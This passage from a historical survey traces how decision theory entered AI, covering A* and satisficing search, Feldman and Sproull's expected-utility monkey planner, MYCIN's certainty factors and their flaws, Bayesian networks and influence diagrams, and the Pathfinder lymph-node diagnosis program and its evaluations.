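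Hart and colleagues pointed out that this second result covers only the number of towns expanded, not the work of computing the estimates. If a town lies 3 units east and 4 units north of the goal, the straight-line distance is 5, which takes a square root to compute. Half the sum of the two differences, 3.5, is quicker to compute and still never too high, so the search is still guaranteed to find the shortest route, though it expands a few more towns. The full sum, 7, exceeds the straight-line distance, so the guarantee no longer holds. But roads are usually a good deal longer than the straight line, so this estimate usually still leads to the shortest route, and often with less work. Hart and colleagues suggested it for someone "satisfied with a solution path whose cost is not necessarily minimal". In effect, a programmer could make the same algorithm optimize or satisfice by changing h.

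A* therefore maximizes in one sense, since it finds the path that scores best on a numerical measure. It maximizes expected utility only trivially, because every road has a known length and the program needs no probabilities.

### The cheapest way to find any solution

Simon and the statistician Joseph Kadane brought in probabilities in 1975, in an article on problems with what they called all-or-none solutions. In these problems one solution is as good as another, as with the Logic Theorist's proofs, so the only thing to economize on is the search. In the model, as Geiger and Barnett (1991) describe it in *Optimal Satisficing Tree Searches*, treasure chests are buried at some of several sites. The digger knows the cost of digging at each site and the probability that it holds a chest, and stops at the first chest found.

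Suppose site A has a 0.6 chance of success and costs 6, and site B has a 0.3 chance and costs 2. The digger who starts with B pays 2, and seven times in ten must go on to A and pay 6 more:

2 + 0.7 × 6 = 6.2

Starting with A costs 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 on average. Starting with B costs less, although A is twice as likely to hold a chest.

The general rule comes from subtracting one total from the other. Write p for a site's chance of success and c for its cost. Starting with A costs more than starting with B by

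p(B) × c(A) − p(A) × c(B)

which is 0.3 × 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.6 in the example. This is positive exactly when p(B)/c(B) is larger than p(A)/c(A). So the digger should rank the sites by probability divided by cost, here 0.15 for B and 0.1 for A. The rule extends to any number of sites, because exchanging two neighbours in the order changes neither the cost of the digging before them nor the chance of having to dig after them.

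The problem becomes harder when the digger must remove one layer to reach the next. Suppose there is a third site, C, where the top layer costs 1 and never contains anything, while the layer below costs 2 and has a 0.6 chance of a chest. A digger who compares only the layers within reach leaves C until last, for an average cost of 7.04. But C's two layers together cost 3 and have a 0.6 chance, a chance-to-cost ratio of 0.2, which is the best of the three sites. Digging C, then B, then A lowers the average cost to 5.48. Geiger and Barnett give an algorithm that finds the best order by repeatedly merging a promising layer with the one above it. It is fast when there is only one way down to each layer. For more complicated arrangements, Orponen and Greiner (1990) note that finding the best order is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

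Simon's own work thus includes a searcher who satisfices by accepting any chest and optimizes by digging in the order with the lowest expected cost. A theorem prover could use the same rule to choose its next subproblem if it had the estimates that the Logic Theorist lacked. But like the optimal house seller, the searcher must know the odds in advance.

### The hungry monkey

Jerome Feldman and Robert Sproull went further and proposed a robot planner that would choose its actions by expected utility. Feldman and Sproull (1977), in *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II*, adapted a standard puzzle that the General Problem Solver had solved. In the puzzle, a monkey gets bananas that hang out of reach in four steps: it walks to a box, pushes it under the bananas, climbs on it, and eats. Feldman and Sproull put four boxes in the room and asked which one the monkey should use. A purely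 symbolic planner had no basis for preferring any of them.

They gave eating a utility of 200 and each step a cost. For the best box, the walk costs 13, the push 36, the climb 20 and the eating 5, which leaves 126 if all goes well. But some of the boxes are cardboard and collapse under the monkey. Each is wooden with probability 0.8. When a box collapses, the monkey has spent 13 + 36 + 20 = 69 for nothing, so the plan's expected utility is

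0.8 × 126 + 0.2 × (−69) = 87

The planner then tries to improve the plan, and keeps a change if the number rises. It can add a recovery step, or a test of whether the box is wooden. Feldman and Sproull worked out these cases:

| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Use the box untested and give up if it collapses | 87 |
| Use it untested and try another box if it collapses | 96 |
| Test it close up (cost 10, always right), and give up if it is cardboard | 88 |
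| Test it from a distance (cost 20, right nine times in ten), and give up if it seems to be cardboard | 69 |
| Use both tests | 63 |
| Use the best combination of these tests and recovery steps | 105 |
| Test every box perfectly and for free | 121 |

The close-up test saves the monkey a wasted push and climb, worth 56, one time in five. It therefore saves 11.2 on average and uses 10, so it is barely worth doing. The test from a distance could save the walk as well, but it uses twice as much and sometimes rejects a good box. Decision theorists call the gain from such a test the value of information, and a planner that doesn't use numbers cannot compute it.

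Feldman and Sproull suggested A* as one way to find the best plan. Their planner maximizes utility instead of minimizing cost, so the usual condition on A*'s estimates reverses, and the planner must never underestimate the value of an unfinished plan. A related method discards any plan whose most optimistic value is below the average value that another plan is sure to achieve. In the example, this eliminates the other three boxes as first choices.

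They also considered when the monkey should stop planning and move. At each moment the system compares looking, thinking and acting, and does whichever has the highest utility. Since the value of more thinking is hard to estimate, they proposed a crude limit, which was to stop when further planning would use up more utility than it could add. For the plan worth 96, they calculated an upper bound of 104, so a planner should act if further thought would use up more than 8. This bound was too low, because it allowed for better recovery plans but not for tests, and the best plan with tests reaches 105. Sproull took up the same question in his thesis, *Strategy Construction using a Synthesis of Heuristic and Decision Theoretic Methods* (1977), which used a model of a traveller's preferences to organize the search for good plans. He concluded that a planner should aim for the best total result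 after subtracting the utility used up by planning, rather than for the optimal plan. This was an early form of what researchers later studied as metareasoning.

The monkey was a worked example, and Feldman and Sproull reported no trial of the whole scheme on a robot. Their evidence that decision theory helped a working program came from vision. In 1974 Feldman and Yakimovsky had written a program that used Bayesian decision theory to divide an image into meaningful regions, and Feldman and Sproull described it as quite successful. The monkey example does show that a planner can use one formula to answer questions that a symbolic planner would need many separate rules to cover, such as which box to use, whether to test it and what to do if it breaks. But the planner's choices depend on numbers that someone must supply beforehand. The 200, the 0.8 and the reliability of each test were all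 assumptions.

### Rationality as reaching a goal

Most AI researchers of the time thought instead that a rational machine should do what it can prove will achieve its goal. John McCarthy had set out this view in 1958 in *Programs with Common Sense*, which proposed the Advice Taker, a program that would hold its knowledge as sentences in logic. In his main example, the program is at a desk at home and its goal is to get to the airport. From sentences about where the car is, what one can walk to and where one can drive, it deduces that walking to the car and then driving will get it to the airport. It then deduces that it should walk to the car, and this conclusion triggers the action.

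Newell turned the idea into a general principle in "The Knowledge Level", his 1980 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. If an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. The principle lets an observer predict a system's behaviour from its goals and knowledge, without knowing how its program works. Economists use expected utility for much the same purpose, but Newell's principle needs no numbers. If two actions would both reach the goal, either is acceptable under the principle.

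The hungry monkey example shows the problem with leaving out utilities and probabilities. If the monkey knows that all four boxes are wooden, Newell's principle allows it to choose any of them, including the one that takes the most pushing. If each box has a 0.8 chance of being wooden, the monkey doesn't know that any particular box will hold it, so the principle gives no reason to choose one. It doesn't even support trying all four in turn, because there is a small chance (0.2⁴, or about one in 600, if the boxes are independent) that all are cardboard. A defender can add a goal of saving effort, or let "know" mean "be fairly confident". But then someone has to specify how much effort is worth how much risk, which is what utilities and probabilities are used for.

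In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), McCarthy and Patrick Hayes considered the proposal to attach a probability to every sentence in a logical system. They agreed that a reasoning program would eventually need to make statements about probabilities. They objected to putting numbers on everything, partly because it was unclear how to assign them to general statements about all or some things of a kind, and partly because the information needed to assign them is not ordinarily available. Someone may know that cardboard boxes tend to collapse without knowing how often. McCarthy and Hayes thought a formalism that required the number was inadequate for representing knowledge, because it could not express what that person knows.

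The objection is strong against a system that needs an exact probability for every sentence, but weaker against a planner that needs probabilities only precise enough to make a decision. For the monkey's best box, the plan without tests is worth 195p − 69, where p is the probability that the box is wooden. This is better than giving up whenever p is above about 0.35, so a monkey that thinks the box is probably wooden can decide to try it without a more precise estimate. Feldman and Sproull recommended checks of this kind, known as sensitivity analysis. They calculated, for example, that one of the other boxes would become the better choice only if its probability of being wooden were more than 0.11 higher.

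Rough numbers suffice here because the problem has so few of them, but many more are needed as evidence is added. Ten yes-or-no tests can come out in 1,024 combinations. Unless the designer can assume that some of the tests are independent, Bayes' rule requires 1,023 separate probabilities for every hypothesis, and over a million for twenty tests. The independence assumption is convenient but often false. For example, Feldman and Sproull noted that two visual tests of the same box may both go wrong in dim light.

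Henrion, Breese and Horvitz (1991), in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, recall that some early programs for medical diagnosis used Bayesian methods, but that many AI researchers soon lost interest in decision theory, which they saw as hopelessly intractable and too limited to express the structure of human knowledge. Both complaints were reasonable in the 1970s, because the number of possible plans grew with every test and recovery step, and a table of probabilities conveys little of what an expert knows about why a symptom goes with a disease. Feldman and Sproull themselves conceded much of this. They described the demand for conditional probabilities as "particularly painful" and noted that it had already led researchers to invent other rules for combining evidence, including Edward Shortliffe's for the medical program MYCIN. Researchers had no good way to manage with far fewer probabilities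 until Bayesian networks were developed in the 1980s.

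## From MYCIN's certainty factors to Bayesian networks and Pathfinder

Feldman and Sproull had to invent the numbers even for a monkey with four boxes and two tests. A doctor treating an infection before the laboratory has identified the organism has far more possibilities to weigh. In the mid-1970s Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, at Stanford, took on this problem with MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on meningitis and blood infections. They attached a single number to each rule of thumb instead of using full tables of probabilities. Over the following decade, other researchers worked out the assumptions behind those numbers and developed a way of using probabilities without full tables.

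### Rules with a number attached

MYCIN stored medical knowledge as if-then rules, each with a certainty factor between −1 and 1. A positive factor means that the conditions raise the expert's belief in the conclusion, and a negative factor means that they lower it. One meningitis rule applied when, among other conditions, the patient had a link to an area where a rival fungal infection is common and a test for the fungus cryptococcus was not positive. The rule counted against cryptococcus with a strength of 0.5.

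Like the Logic Theorist, MYCIN worked backwards. To find out whether an organism was present, it looked for rules with that conclusion and treated their conditions as new questions, which it answered from other rules or by asking the doctor. One proof is enough to establish a theorem, but a rule with a certainty factor of 0.6 only partly supports its conclusion. MYCIN therefore collected the evidence from all the relevant rules instead of stopping at the first one that succeeded.

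To do this it needed some arithmetic. If a condition was itself uncertain, MYCIN multiplied, so a condition with a certainty of 0.8 and a rule with a factor of 0.6 gave 0.48. If two rules supported the same conclusion with factors x and y, it combined them as

x + y(1 − x)

If two rules support the same conclusion with certainty factors of 0.6 and 0.5, the combined factor is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 below certainty, and the second closes half of it. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total never goes above 1.

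With certainty factors, an expert had to supply only one number per rule, did not have to estimate how common each infection was, and could add a rule without changing the others. Other builders of rule-based systems adopted the method, and Heckerman's *The Certainty Factor Model* describes it as having become their standard approach to uncertainty.

### Ten cases of meningitis

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues compared the program with doctors. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from the records of a county hospital. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed drugs from the same written summaries. The treatment the patients had received made a tenth set of prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all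 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer program.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most evaluators, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
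| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty member | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best faculty member by two ratings out of eighty, on ten cases, so the trial supports the claim that it prescribed about as well as specialists, but not that it prescribed better. The specialists also disagreed a good deal. For one patient, four evaluators chose penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

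The trial is weaker evidence for certainty factors than for MYCIN as a whole. A drug that works against several likely organisms remains a good choice even if the program's estimates of their relative likelihood are somewhat wrong. Yu and colleagues attributed the program's success to its detailed, up-to-date knowledge of meningitis and to its systematic approach, which always included checking for rare diseases. They did not credit the rule for combining certainty factors, and a different rule might have worked as well with the same knowledge.

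### The same evidence, counted twice

Adams had compared certainty factors with probability theory as early as 1976, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*. A decade later David Heckerman, who was working on a medical program of his own, found an exact translation for the combining rule. It uses odds, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule updates the odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio λ, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992), in *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, give the factor of a supporting rule as

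CF = (λ − 1)/λ

A factor of 0.6 then corresponds to a λ of 2.5, and a factor of 0.5 to a λ of 2. Multiplying the two gives 5, and (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8, which is MYCIN's answer. The combining rule is therefore Bayes' rule on another scale. Like multiplying the ratios, it is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, both among patients who have the disease and among those who do not.

Signs that share a cause other than the disease can break this condition. Suppose that half of the patients with an infection have a headache, compared with a fifth of other patients, and that 60% have a stiff neck, compared with 30%. The likelihood ratios are 2.5 and 2, so the certainty factors are 0.6 and 0.5. Suppose also that one swelling produces both signs, and that everyone with the headache has the stiff neck. Then 50% of infected patients and 20% of the others have both signs. The pair has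 a likelihood ratio of 2.5 and a factor of 0.6, the same as the headache alone, because the stiff neck adds no evidence once the headache is known. MYCIN's rule gives 0.8 because it counts the swelling twice. If one patient in ten has the infection, the correct probability of infection for a patient with both signs is 22%, but the rule's answer corresponds to 36%.

Someone who notices the connection can replace the two rules with a single rule for both signs. But then she has to consider how every new rule relates to the old ones, and much of the method's appeal was that rules were easy to add separately.

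Early diagnostic programs had already used the simple Bayes model, which explicitly assumes that a patient has exactly one disease and that the findings are independent given that disease. Some did very well. Henrion and colleagues cite one by de Dombal's group that averaged over 90% correct diagnoses of acute abdominal pain, against 65% to 80% for expert physicians. Critics replied that the independence assumption would cause serious errors in larger domains, and one group found that accuracy did fall as the number of features grew. MYCIN's certainty factors did not avoid this problem, because with more than two possible diseases they need a stronger assumption than simple Bayes does.

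An example with three equally common diseases, D, E and F, illustrates the difference. Each of two signs appears in 50% of patients with D, 90% with E and 10% with F, and the signs are independent within each disease. Each sign also appears in 50% of patients without D, so both get a factor of 0 for D, and under MYCIN's rule they have no effect on belief in D. But a patient with both signs probably has E. The two signs appear together in 25% of patients with D, 81% with E and 1% with F, so the simple Bayes model lowers the probability of D from 33% to 23%.

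Certainty factors also leave out how common a disease is. A factor measures a change in belief, but MYCIN compared infections by their total factors, which amounts to assuming that all of them are equally common. Evidence with a λ of 5 raises the probability of a disease that affects one patient in ten to 36%, but raises that of a disease that affects one in a thousand only to about 0.5%. Henrion and colleagues give the example of mononucleosis, which is fairly common, and Hodgkin's disease, which is rare but can look similar in a lymph-node biopsy.

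Heckerman and colleagues traced these troubles to an analogy with logic. Someone who knows that two lines are parallel can conclude that they never meet, however she learned it and whatever else she knows. With uncertain rules, both can matter. For example, a rule might raise belief in appendicitis, with a certainty factor of 0.7, when a patient has peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen. Vaginal bleeding makes a ruptured ectopic pregnancy more likely, which makes peritonitis more likely, so the rule raises belief in appendicitis. That belief should go down, because a ruptured pregnancy would already explain the peritonitis.

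### Networks of local tables

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed an alternative between 1982 and 1988. According to *Introduction to This Special Issue* (Haddawy, 1999), his book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) was the first on Bayesian networks. Many researchers at the time called them belief networks.

A Bayesian network is a graph in which each node is a variable and arrows run from some variables to others, never in a circle. The nodes with arrows into a variable are its parents. Each variable has a table with the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. The missing arrows matter as much as the ones that are there, because they state that a variable is independent of everything not downstream of it, given its parents. The probability of any complete state of affairs is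 then a product of entries from the tables:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Henrion and colleagues use a small network about sneezing. A cat can set off an allergy attack, and both an allergy attack and a cold can cause sneezing. The product is

P(cat) × P(allergy | cat) × P(cold) × P(sneezing | allergy, cold)

The four tables need 1, 2, 1 and 4 numbers, or 8 in all, while a table of every combination of the four variables needs 15. The saving grows quickly with the number of variables. Thirty yes-or-no variables with at most three parents each need no more than 240 numbers, while the full table needs more than a billion. The expert also cannot contradict herself, because any entries that are valid probabilities define one consistent distribution. Inconsistent probabilities had been a problem for PROSPECTOR, a rule-based program that helped geologists look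 for mineral deposits and attached probabilities to both propositions and rules.

Suppose a woman starts sneezing at a friend's house. The chance that the friend has a cat is 0.2. The chance that the woman has an allergy attack is 0.6 with a cat and 0.1 without, which makes 0.2 overall. The chance that she has a cold is 0.1. A cold or an allergy attack alone makes her sneeze with probability 0.8. If she has both, she sneezes unless both fail to make her sneeze, so the probability is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. If she has neither, she does not sneeze. For each of the four combinations of cold and allergy attack, the table gives the probability that it occurs and she sneezes, before and after she sees a cat.

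| Cold | Allergy attack | Chance of sneezing | With sneezing, no news about a cat | With sneezing, given a cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.96 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.96 = 0.0192 | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.96 = 0.0576 |
| yes | no | 0.8 | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0640 | 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.0320 |
| no | yes | 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.1440 | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.4320 |
| no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.2272 | 0.5216 |

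The probability of a cold is the sum of the first two rows divided by the total. Sneezing raises it from 0.1 to 0.0832/0.2272, or 0.37. Seeing a cat then lowers it to 0.0896/0.5216, or 0.17, while learning that there is no cat raises it to 0.53. Cats do not prevent colds, and before she sneezed, seeing a cat would not have changed the probability that she had one. But once she has sneezed, evidence for one cause makes the other less necessary as an explanation, and so less likely. Researchers call this explaining away.

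A cat in the house offers another explanation for sneezing and so makes a cold less likely, but certainty factors cannot reproduce this effect. Sneezing is 5.2 times as likely with a cold as without, so the rule from sneezing to a cold has a factor of 0.81. A cat by itself has no bearing on colds, so its factor is 0, and the combined factor stays at 0.81 with or without a cat. A programmer could add a special rule for sneezing in a house without cats, but would have to foresee every such case.

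The network also stores the probabilities that people find easier to estimate. The probability that a cold makes someone sneeze is fairly stable, while the probability that a sneeze means a cold depends on the season and people's allergies. A rule-based diagnostic program needs the second probability, whereas a network stores the first and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the second.

Tables can still get too large when a variable has many parents. A symptom with ten possible causes needs 1,024 numbers. The sneezing calculation above avoids this by assuming that each cause independently produces the symptom or fails to. Under this assumption, called a noisy-OR, ten causes need ten numbers, plus one if the symptom can also appear without any of them. A network version of QMR, a program covering about 600 diseases in internal medicine, used the noisy-OR to describe the links between diseases and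 roughly 4,000 findings with about 40,000 numbers.

### Where exact calculation breaks down

Adding up rows works for four variables, but every further yes-or-no variable doubles the number of rows. Kim and Pearl showed in 1983 how to avoid this when there is at most one path between any two nodes, as in the sneezing network. Each node sends its neighbours a short summary of the evidence on its side of the network, and the work grows in proportion to the number of variables.

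Most real networks contain loops. If winter makes colds more common and also keeps cats indoors, evidence about the season affects the probability of sneezing by two routes. A node that multiplied the two summaries as if they were independent would count the season twice, the same mistake MYCIN made with the swelling. Exact methods avoid this by handling groups of variables together, but the computing time grows exponentially with the size of the groups. Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in arbitrary networks is NP-hard, so a network may need few numbers and still take far too long to calculate with.

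Performance in practice varied with the shape of the network. Henrion and colleagues report that HUGIN took under five seconds to make a diagnosis on a network of about 1,000 nodes for muscle and nerve disorders. Exact methods appeared unable to handle the network version of QMR, which had about 4,500 nodes and many intersecting loops, so researchers turned to approximations.

### Decisions and the value of a question

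A Bayesian network represents probabilities but not decisions or preferences. Ronald Howard and James Matheson, who worked in decision analysis, the practical side of decision theory, developed a closely related diagram that includes all three. Their influence diagram adds two kinds of node to the network. A decision node holds the options open to the decision maker, and the arrows into it show what she will know when she decides. A value node holds her utilities for the outcomes. In Henrion and colleagues' medical example, a patient with chest pain decides first whether to have an angiogram, a test that images the arteries, and then whether to have heart surgery. The value node combines years of life, quality of life and cost. Evaluating the diagram means finding the choices with the highest expected utility.

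Suppose the sneezing woman was going to visit her frail grandmother that evening. She gives a utility of 10 to visiting without a cold, −20 to visiting with one, and 0 to staying at home. If p is the probability that she has a cold, a visit has an expected utility of

10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p

She should go only if p is below 1/3. At 0.37 the visit is worth −1, so she stays at home. But she could first ask her friend whether there is a cat. Given that she is sneezing, the chance that there is one is 0.2 × 0.5216/0.2272, or 0.46. If there is a cat, p drops to 0.17, the visit is worth 4.8, and she goes. If there isn't, she stays at home, as she would have without asking. Asking is therefore worth 0.46 × 4.8, or about 2.2, and she should ask if the trouble of doing so is less than that. This is the value of information, which Feldman and Sproull had worked out for the monkey's tests.

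If infecting her grandmother had a utility of −100, she would go only if p were below 1/11. The answer about the cat would change her beliefs as much as before, but she would stay at home either way, so the question would have no value. A program that always asks the question that most reduces its uncertainty will therefore sometimes ask questions whose answers cannot change the decision.

### Pathfinder

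Pathfinder applied the whole method to a difficult task, helping pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes from tissue under a microscope. David Heckerman, Eric Horvitz and Lawrence Fagan, at Stanford, and the pathologist Bharat Nathwani, at the University of Southern California, began the project in 1983. The program covered more than 60 diseases, from harmless infections to cancers, and more than 130 features. Heckerman and colleagues cite a study of almost 9,000 cases in which experts had to change as many as 65% of general pathologists' diagnoses for certain diseases.

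The team's first version of the program used logical rules, and Nathwani found that it asked many irrelevant questions because it went through them in a fixed order. A later version combined evidence by the Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to probability, and he was satisfied with its accuracy. The team then switched it to the simple Bayes model without telling him, using the same expert estimates. After several cases he remarked excitedly that the program's diagnoses had improved a great deal. A formal study later confirmed that simple Bayes agreed with the expert more often than either Dempster–Shafer or certainty factors.

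#### How Pathfinder chose its next question

Pathfinder stored a utility for each combination of the disease a patient has and the disease the pathologist diagnoses. The designers decided that these utilities should reflect the patient's preferences, and used Nathwani's as a stand-in by asking him to imagine himself ill. To compare outcomes as different as unnecessary antibiotics and a missed cancer on a single scale, they used the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, which Nathwani valued at $20. If he would pay $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics, that outcome was equivalent to 5 micromorts. For grave outcomes, they asked what chance of immediate, painless death he would accept from a pill that would otherwise cure him. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory uses the same kind of gamble to assign the walker a utility for carrying an umbrella.

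Pathfinder's utility model needed a value for each pairing of a true disease with a diagnosed one, which meant 3,600 values for 60 diseases. Nathwani reduced this to 1,296 by sorting the diseases into 36 groups with identical treatment and prognosis. He then derived more than 80% of the remaining values from simpler judgements instead of assessing them directly. Building the utility model still took about 60 hours.

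At each stage, the program calculated the probability of every disease from the features reported so far. For each remaining feature, it found the best diagnosis after each possible observation and compared its expected utility with that of the current best diagnosis. It then averaged the gain over the possible observations and subtracted the cost of observing the feature. It recommended the feature with the highest result, or advised stopping if no result was above zero.

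Pathfinder was built to maximize expected utility, but it used a heuristic to decide what to ask. It considered only one further feature at a time, because with n features left there are more than 2ⁿ possible sequences of questions. This can fail when two observations are useful only together. In the version where infecting the grandmother has a utility of −100, suppose that a normal temperature is a third as likely with a cold as without. A cat alone lowers p to 0.17, and a normal temperature alone lowers it to 0.16. Both are above 1/11, so neither observation has any value by itself. Together they lower p to 0.06, and she goes. The designers accepted the risk because Nathwani almost always found the program's questions impressive, but they had not tested the effect on Pathfinder's accuracy.

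Pathfinder's designers did not let it recommend a diagnosis. If mononucleosis has a probability of 0.9 and Hodgkin's disease 0.1, one patient may want chemotherapy at once and another may prefer to wait. The diagnosis Pathfinder would choose changed significantly with the utilities, but the questions it asked changed much less. They were similar even under a crude model that counted only confusion between benign and malignant diseases as an error.

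#### Two versions on 53 cases

*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared Pathfinder 1, which used the simple Bayes model, with Pathfinder 2, which used a Bayesian network that recorded which features depend on each other. For example, in certain diseases abundant follicles make it much more likely that the spaces between them have collapsed. The network contained 74,854 probabilities. Nathwani had to estimate 13,736 of them, and the program calculated the rest by treating many diseases alike for a given feature. Building Pathfinder 1 took about 48 hours, and Pathfinder 2 about 85.

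A pathologist who was not a lymph-node specialist entered the features of 53 cases into both versions of Pathfinder. Nathwani rated the two sets of probabilities from 0 to 10 without knowing which version had produced each. Pathfinder 2 scored 0.95 points higher on average, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (permutation test, p = 0.007). It scored more than 1.5 points higher than Pathfinder 1 in 12 cases and more than 1.5 points lower in 3.

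Dependencies between features contributed to 8 of the 12 improvements, but the pathologist had reported features that depend on each other in only 3 of those 8. In the other 5, the network helped because it let Nathwani give better numbers. For instance, he could estimate the colour of a cell separately for each type of cell instead of averaging over the types in his head. Some of the gain was unrelated to networks, since he had learned more about certain cell clusters in the year between the versions.

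In the second comparison, Heckerman and Nathwani calculated how much expected utility a patient would lose from the diagnosis each version's probabilities implied, compared with a standard diagnosis. Pathfinder 1 agreed with the standard in 47 cases and Pathfinder 2 in 50. The average loss with Pathfinder 2 was 16 micromorts, and the improvement over Pathfinder 1 was worth about $6,000 a case, or 300 micromorts at Nathwani's price per micromort. At $400 an hour, the extra work on the network would pay for itself after three cases.

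The $6,000 figure is fragile. Over 53 patients, 300 micromorts each add up to a chance of death of about 0.016, and one serious misdiagnosis could account for all of it. The permutation test for this comparison gave a p-value of 0.08, much weaker evidence than for the ratings. The diagnostic standard is also a problem, because it was Nathwani's own judgement of the reported features, and he had also supplied the program's probabilities. Heckerman and Nathwani did not use the true disease as the standard because the non-specialist's mistakes in recognizing features hid the difference between the versions.

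They concluded that Pathfinder 2 was at least as accurate as its expert, since his loss is zero by definition and the program's was not significantly larger than that. But a small sample can easily miss a real difference. The experiment does show that the network reproduced one expert's reasoning closely, and more closely than simple Bayes did. Evidence that the program helped its users came later. Haddawy reports a 1997 evaluation in which pathologists made significantly more correct diagnoses with the commercial version, Intellipath, than without it.

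### The case for bringing AI and decision theory back together

Horvitz and Heckerman's circle at Stanford thought the lesson went beyond medicine. Horvitz, Breese and Henrion, in *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (1988), surveyed the work so far and argued that AI and the decision sciences "have common roots and strive for similar goals". The article by Henrion and colleagues, a shorter adaptation of this survey, traces both fields to the 1940s, when researchers first developed systematic methods for solving problems and making decisions. It names von Neumann as an ancestor of both because he helped develop expected utility theory and the computer.

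The article also cites Simon's 1955 paper as an example of early AI research on heuristics for decision-theoretic problems. That description fits Simon's appendix on the house seller, but not the rest of the paper, which offered a rival account of how people choose. The shared history includes a dispute over maximization as well as a common origin.

The survey's main argument is that a program acting on uncertain evidence has to weigh probabilities and preferences somehow, and if it uses an improvised formula, its assumptions are still there but hard to see. Probability theory makes them explicit. It does not require large amounts of data, because a probability can express an expert's degree of belief and be updated as data come in. Sensitivity analysis, which Feldman and Sproull had also recommended, shows the user which uncertain numbers affect the result. Decision analysis replaces one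 hard judgement about what to do with many easier ones about how likely things are and how much they matter.

Heckerman and colleagues also argued from consistency. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each exchange and end up with what she started with and less money. They took such arguments as reasons for programs to follow decision theory. That people often do not follow it was a further reason, since an expert system that imitates an expert also copies the expert's mistakes.

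Some researchers who preferred other methods, including Anthony Gorry and Peter Szolovits, had complained that probabilities express an expert's knowledge badly. Critics also doubted that a numerical program could explain its conclusions well enough for users to trust them. The first complaint applies less to a Bayesian network, because an expert can draw and criticize its arrows before anyone assigns a probability. Pathfinder also justified its questions with a chart showing how each possible answer would shift the balance between the two leading diseases. But neither the network's diagram nor the chart gives the kind of reason a doctor would give a colleague.

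Some defended certainty factors and similar methods as better descriptions of how people think. Heckerman and colleagues answered that they knew of no psychological studies to support this, and that simple Bayes had matched the expert best in their own comparison. That comparison covered one domain and measured the expert's conclusions rather than his reasoning, so it does not settle which method better describes human thinking. That question matters little, though, for a program meant to improve on human judgement.

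Glenn Shafer's objection was more fundamental: an ordinary probability cannot separate ignorance from evidence against a hypothesis, because it has to divide the whole amount between the hypothesis and its negation. Suppose a witness whom a doctor considers reliable with probability 0.6 tells her that a patient has been abroad. In the theory that Shafer built on Arthur Dempster's work, the report gives 0.6 support to the trip and leaves the other 0.4 uncommitted, because a report from an unreliable witness is not evidence that the patient stayed at home. The distinction is real, but it does not remove the difficulty of combining evidence. If a second witness with a reliability of 0.5 gives the same report, the theory's rule yields 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, as MYCIN's does, and it too counts the evidence twice if both witnesses heard the story from the same person.

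Fuzzy decision theory deals with vague words rather than uncertain events, and its supporters did not object to probability where terms are precise. The Pathfinder team ran into vague wording when one expert used "rare" for one to five cells of a certain type in a section of tissue, and another expert used it for one to ten. The team asked four experts to agree on definitions, which was not hard. Agreeing on definitions works for a panel of pathologists but would be harder for a program that has to understand ordinary conversation.

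The largest concession to those who favoured rules and logic over fixed networks came from supporters of decision theory. Wellman, Breese and Goldman (1992), in *From knowledge bases to decision models*, considered an airline that must decide whether to replace or repair an engine after a report of smoke. An influence diagram can represent this decision for one aircraft and one flight, but its probabilities may be wrong at another airport, with different spare parts and a different departure time. Logical rules can contain variables and so state facts about every aircraft of a type, whereas a network has to list each case in advance. Wellman and colleagues proposed keeping general knowledge in logical form, with probabilities attached, and having the program build a small decision model for each new case. In Breese's program ALTERID, for example, one entry could state that for any DC-10,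 heavy smoke has a probability of 0.75 with a bearing fault and 0.01 without.

By then Shortliffe, who had helped develop certainty factors, had accepted much of the criticism of them. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which he wrote with Heckerman, concludes that networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors and offer a promising way to build expert systems. Opinion in the wider field took longer to change. Haddawy recalls that researchers founded a workshop on uncertainty in 1985 largely because mainstream AI considered probability impractical. By 1999 he could point to Bayesian models in Microsoft's Office Assistant and NASA's mission control. He described decision theory as a theory for designing agents, but added that it does not supply the computational methods for building them.

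## Bounded optimality, or rational choice when computation is costly

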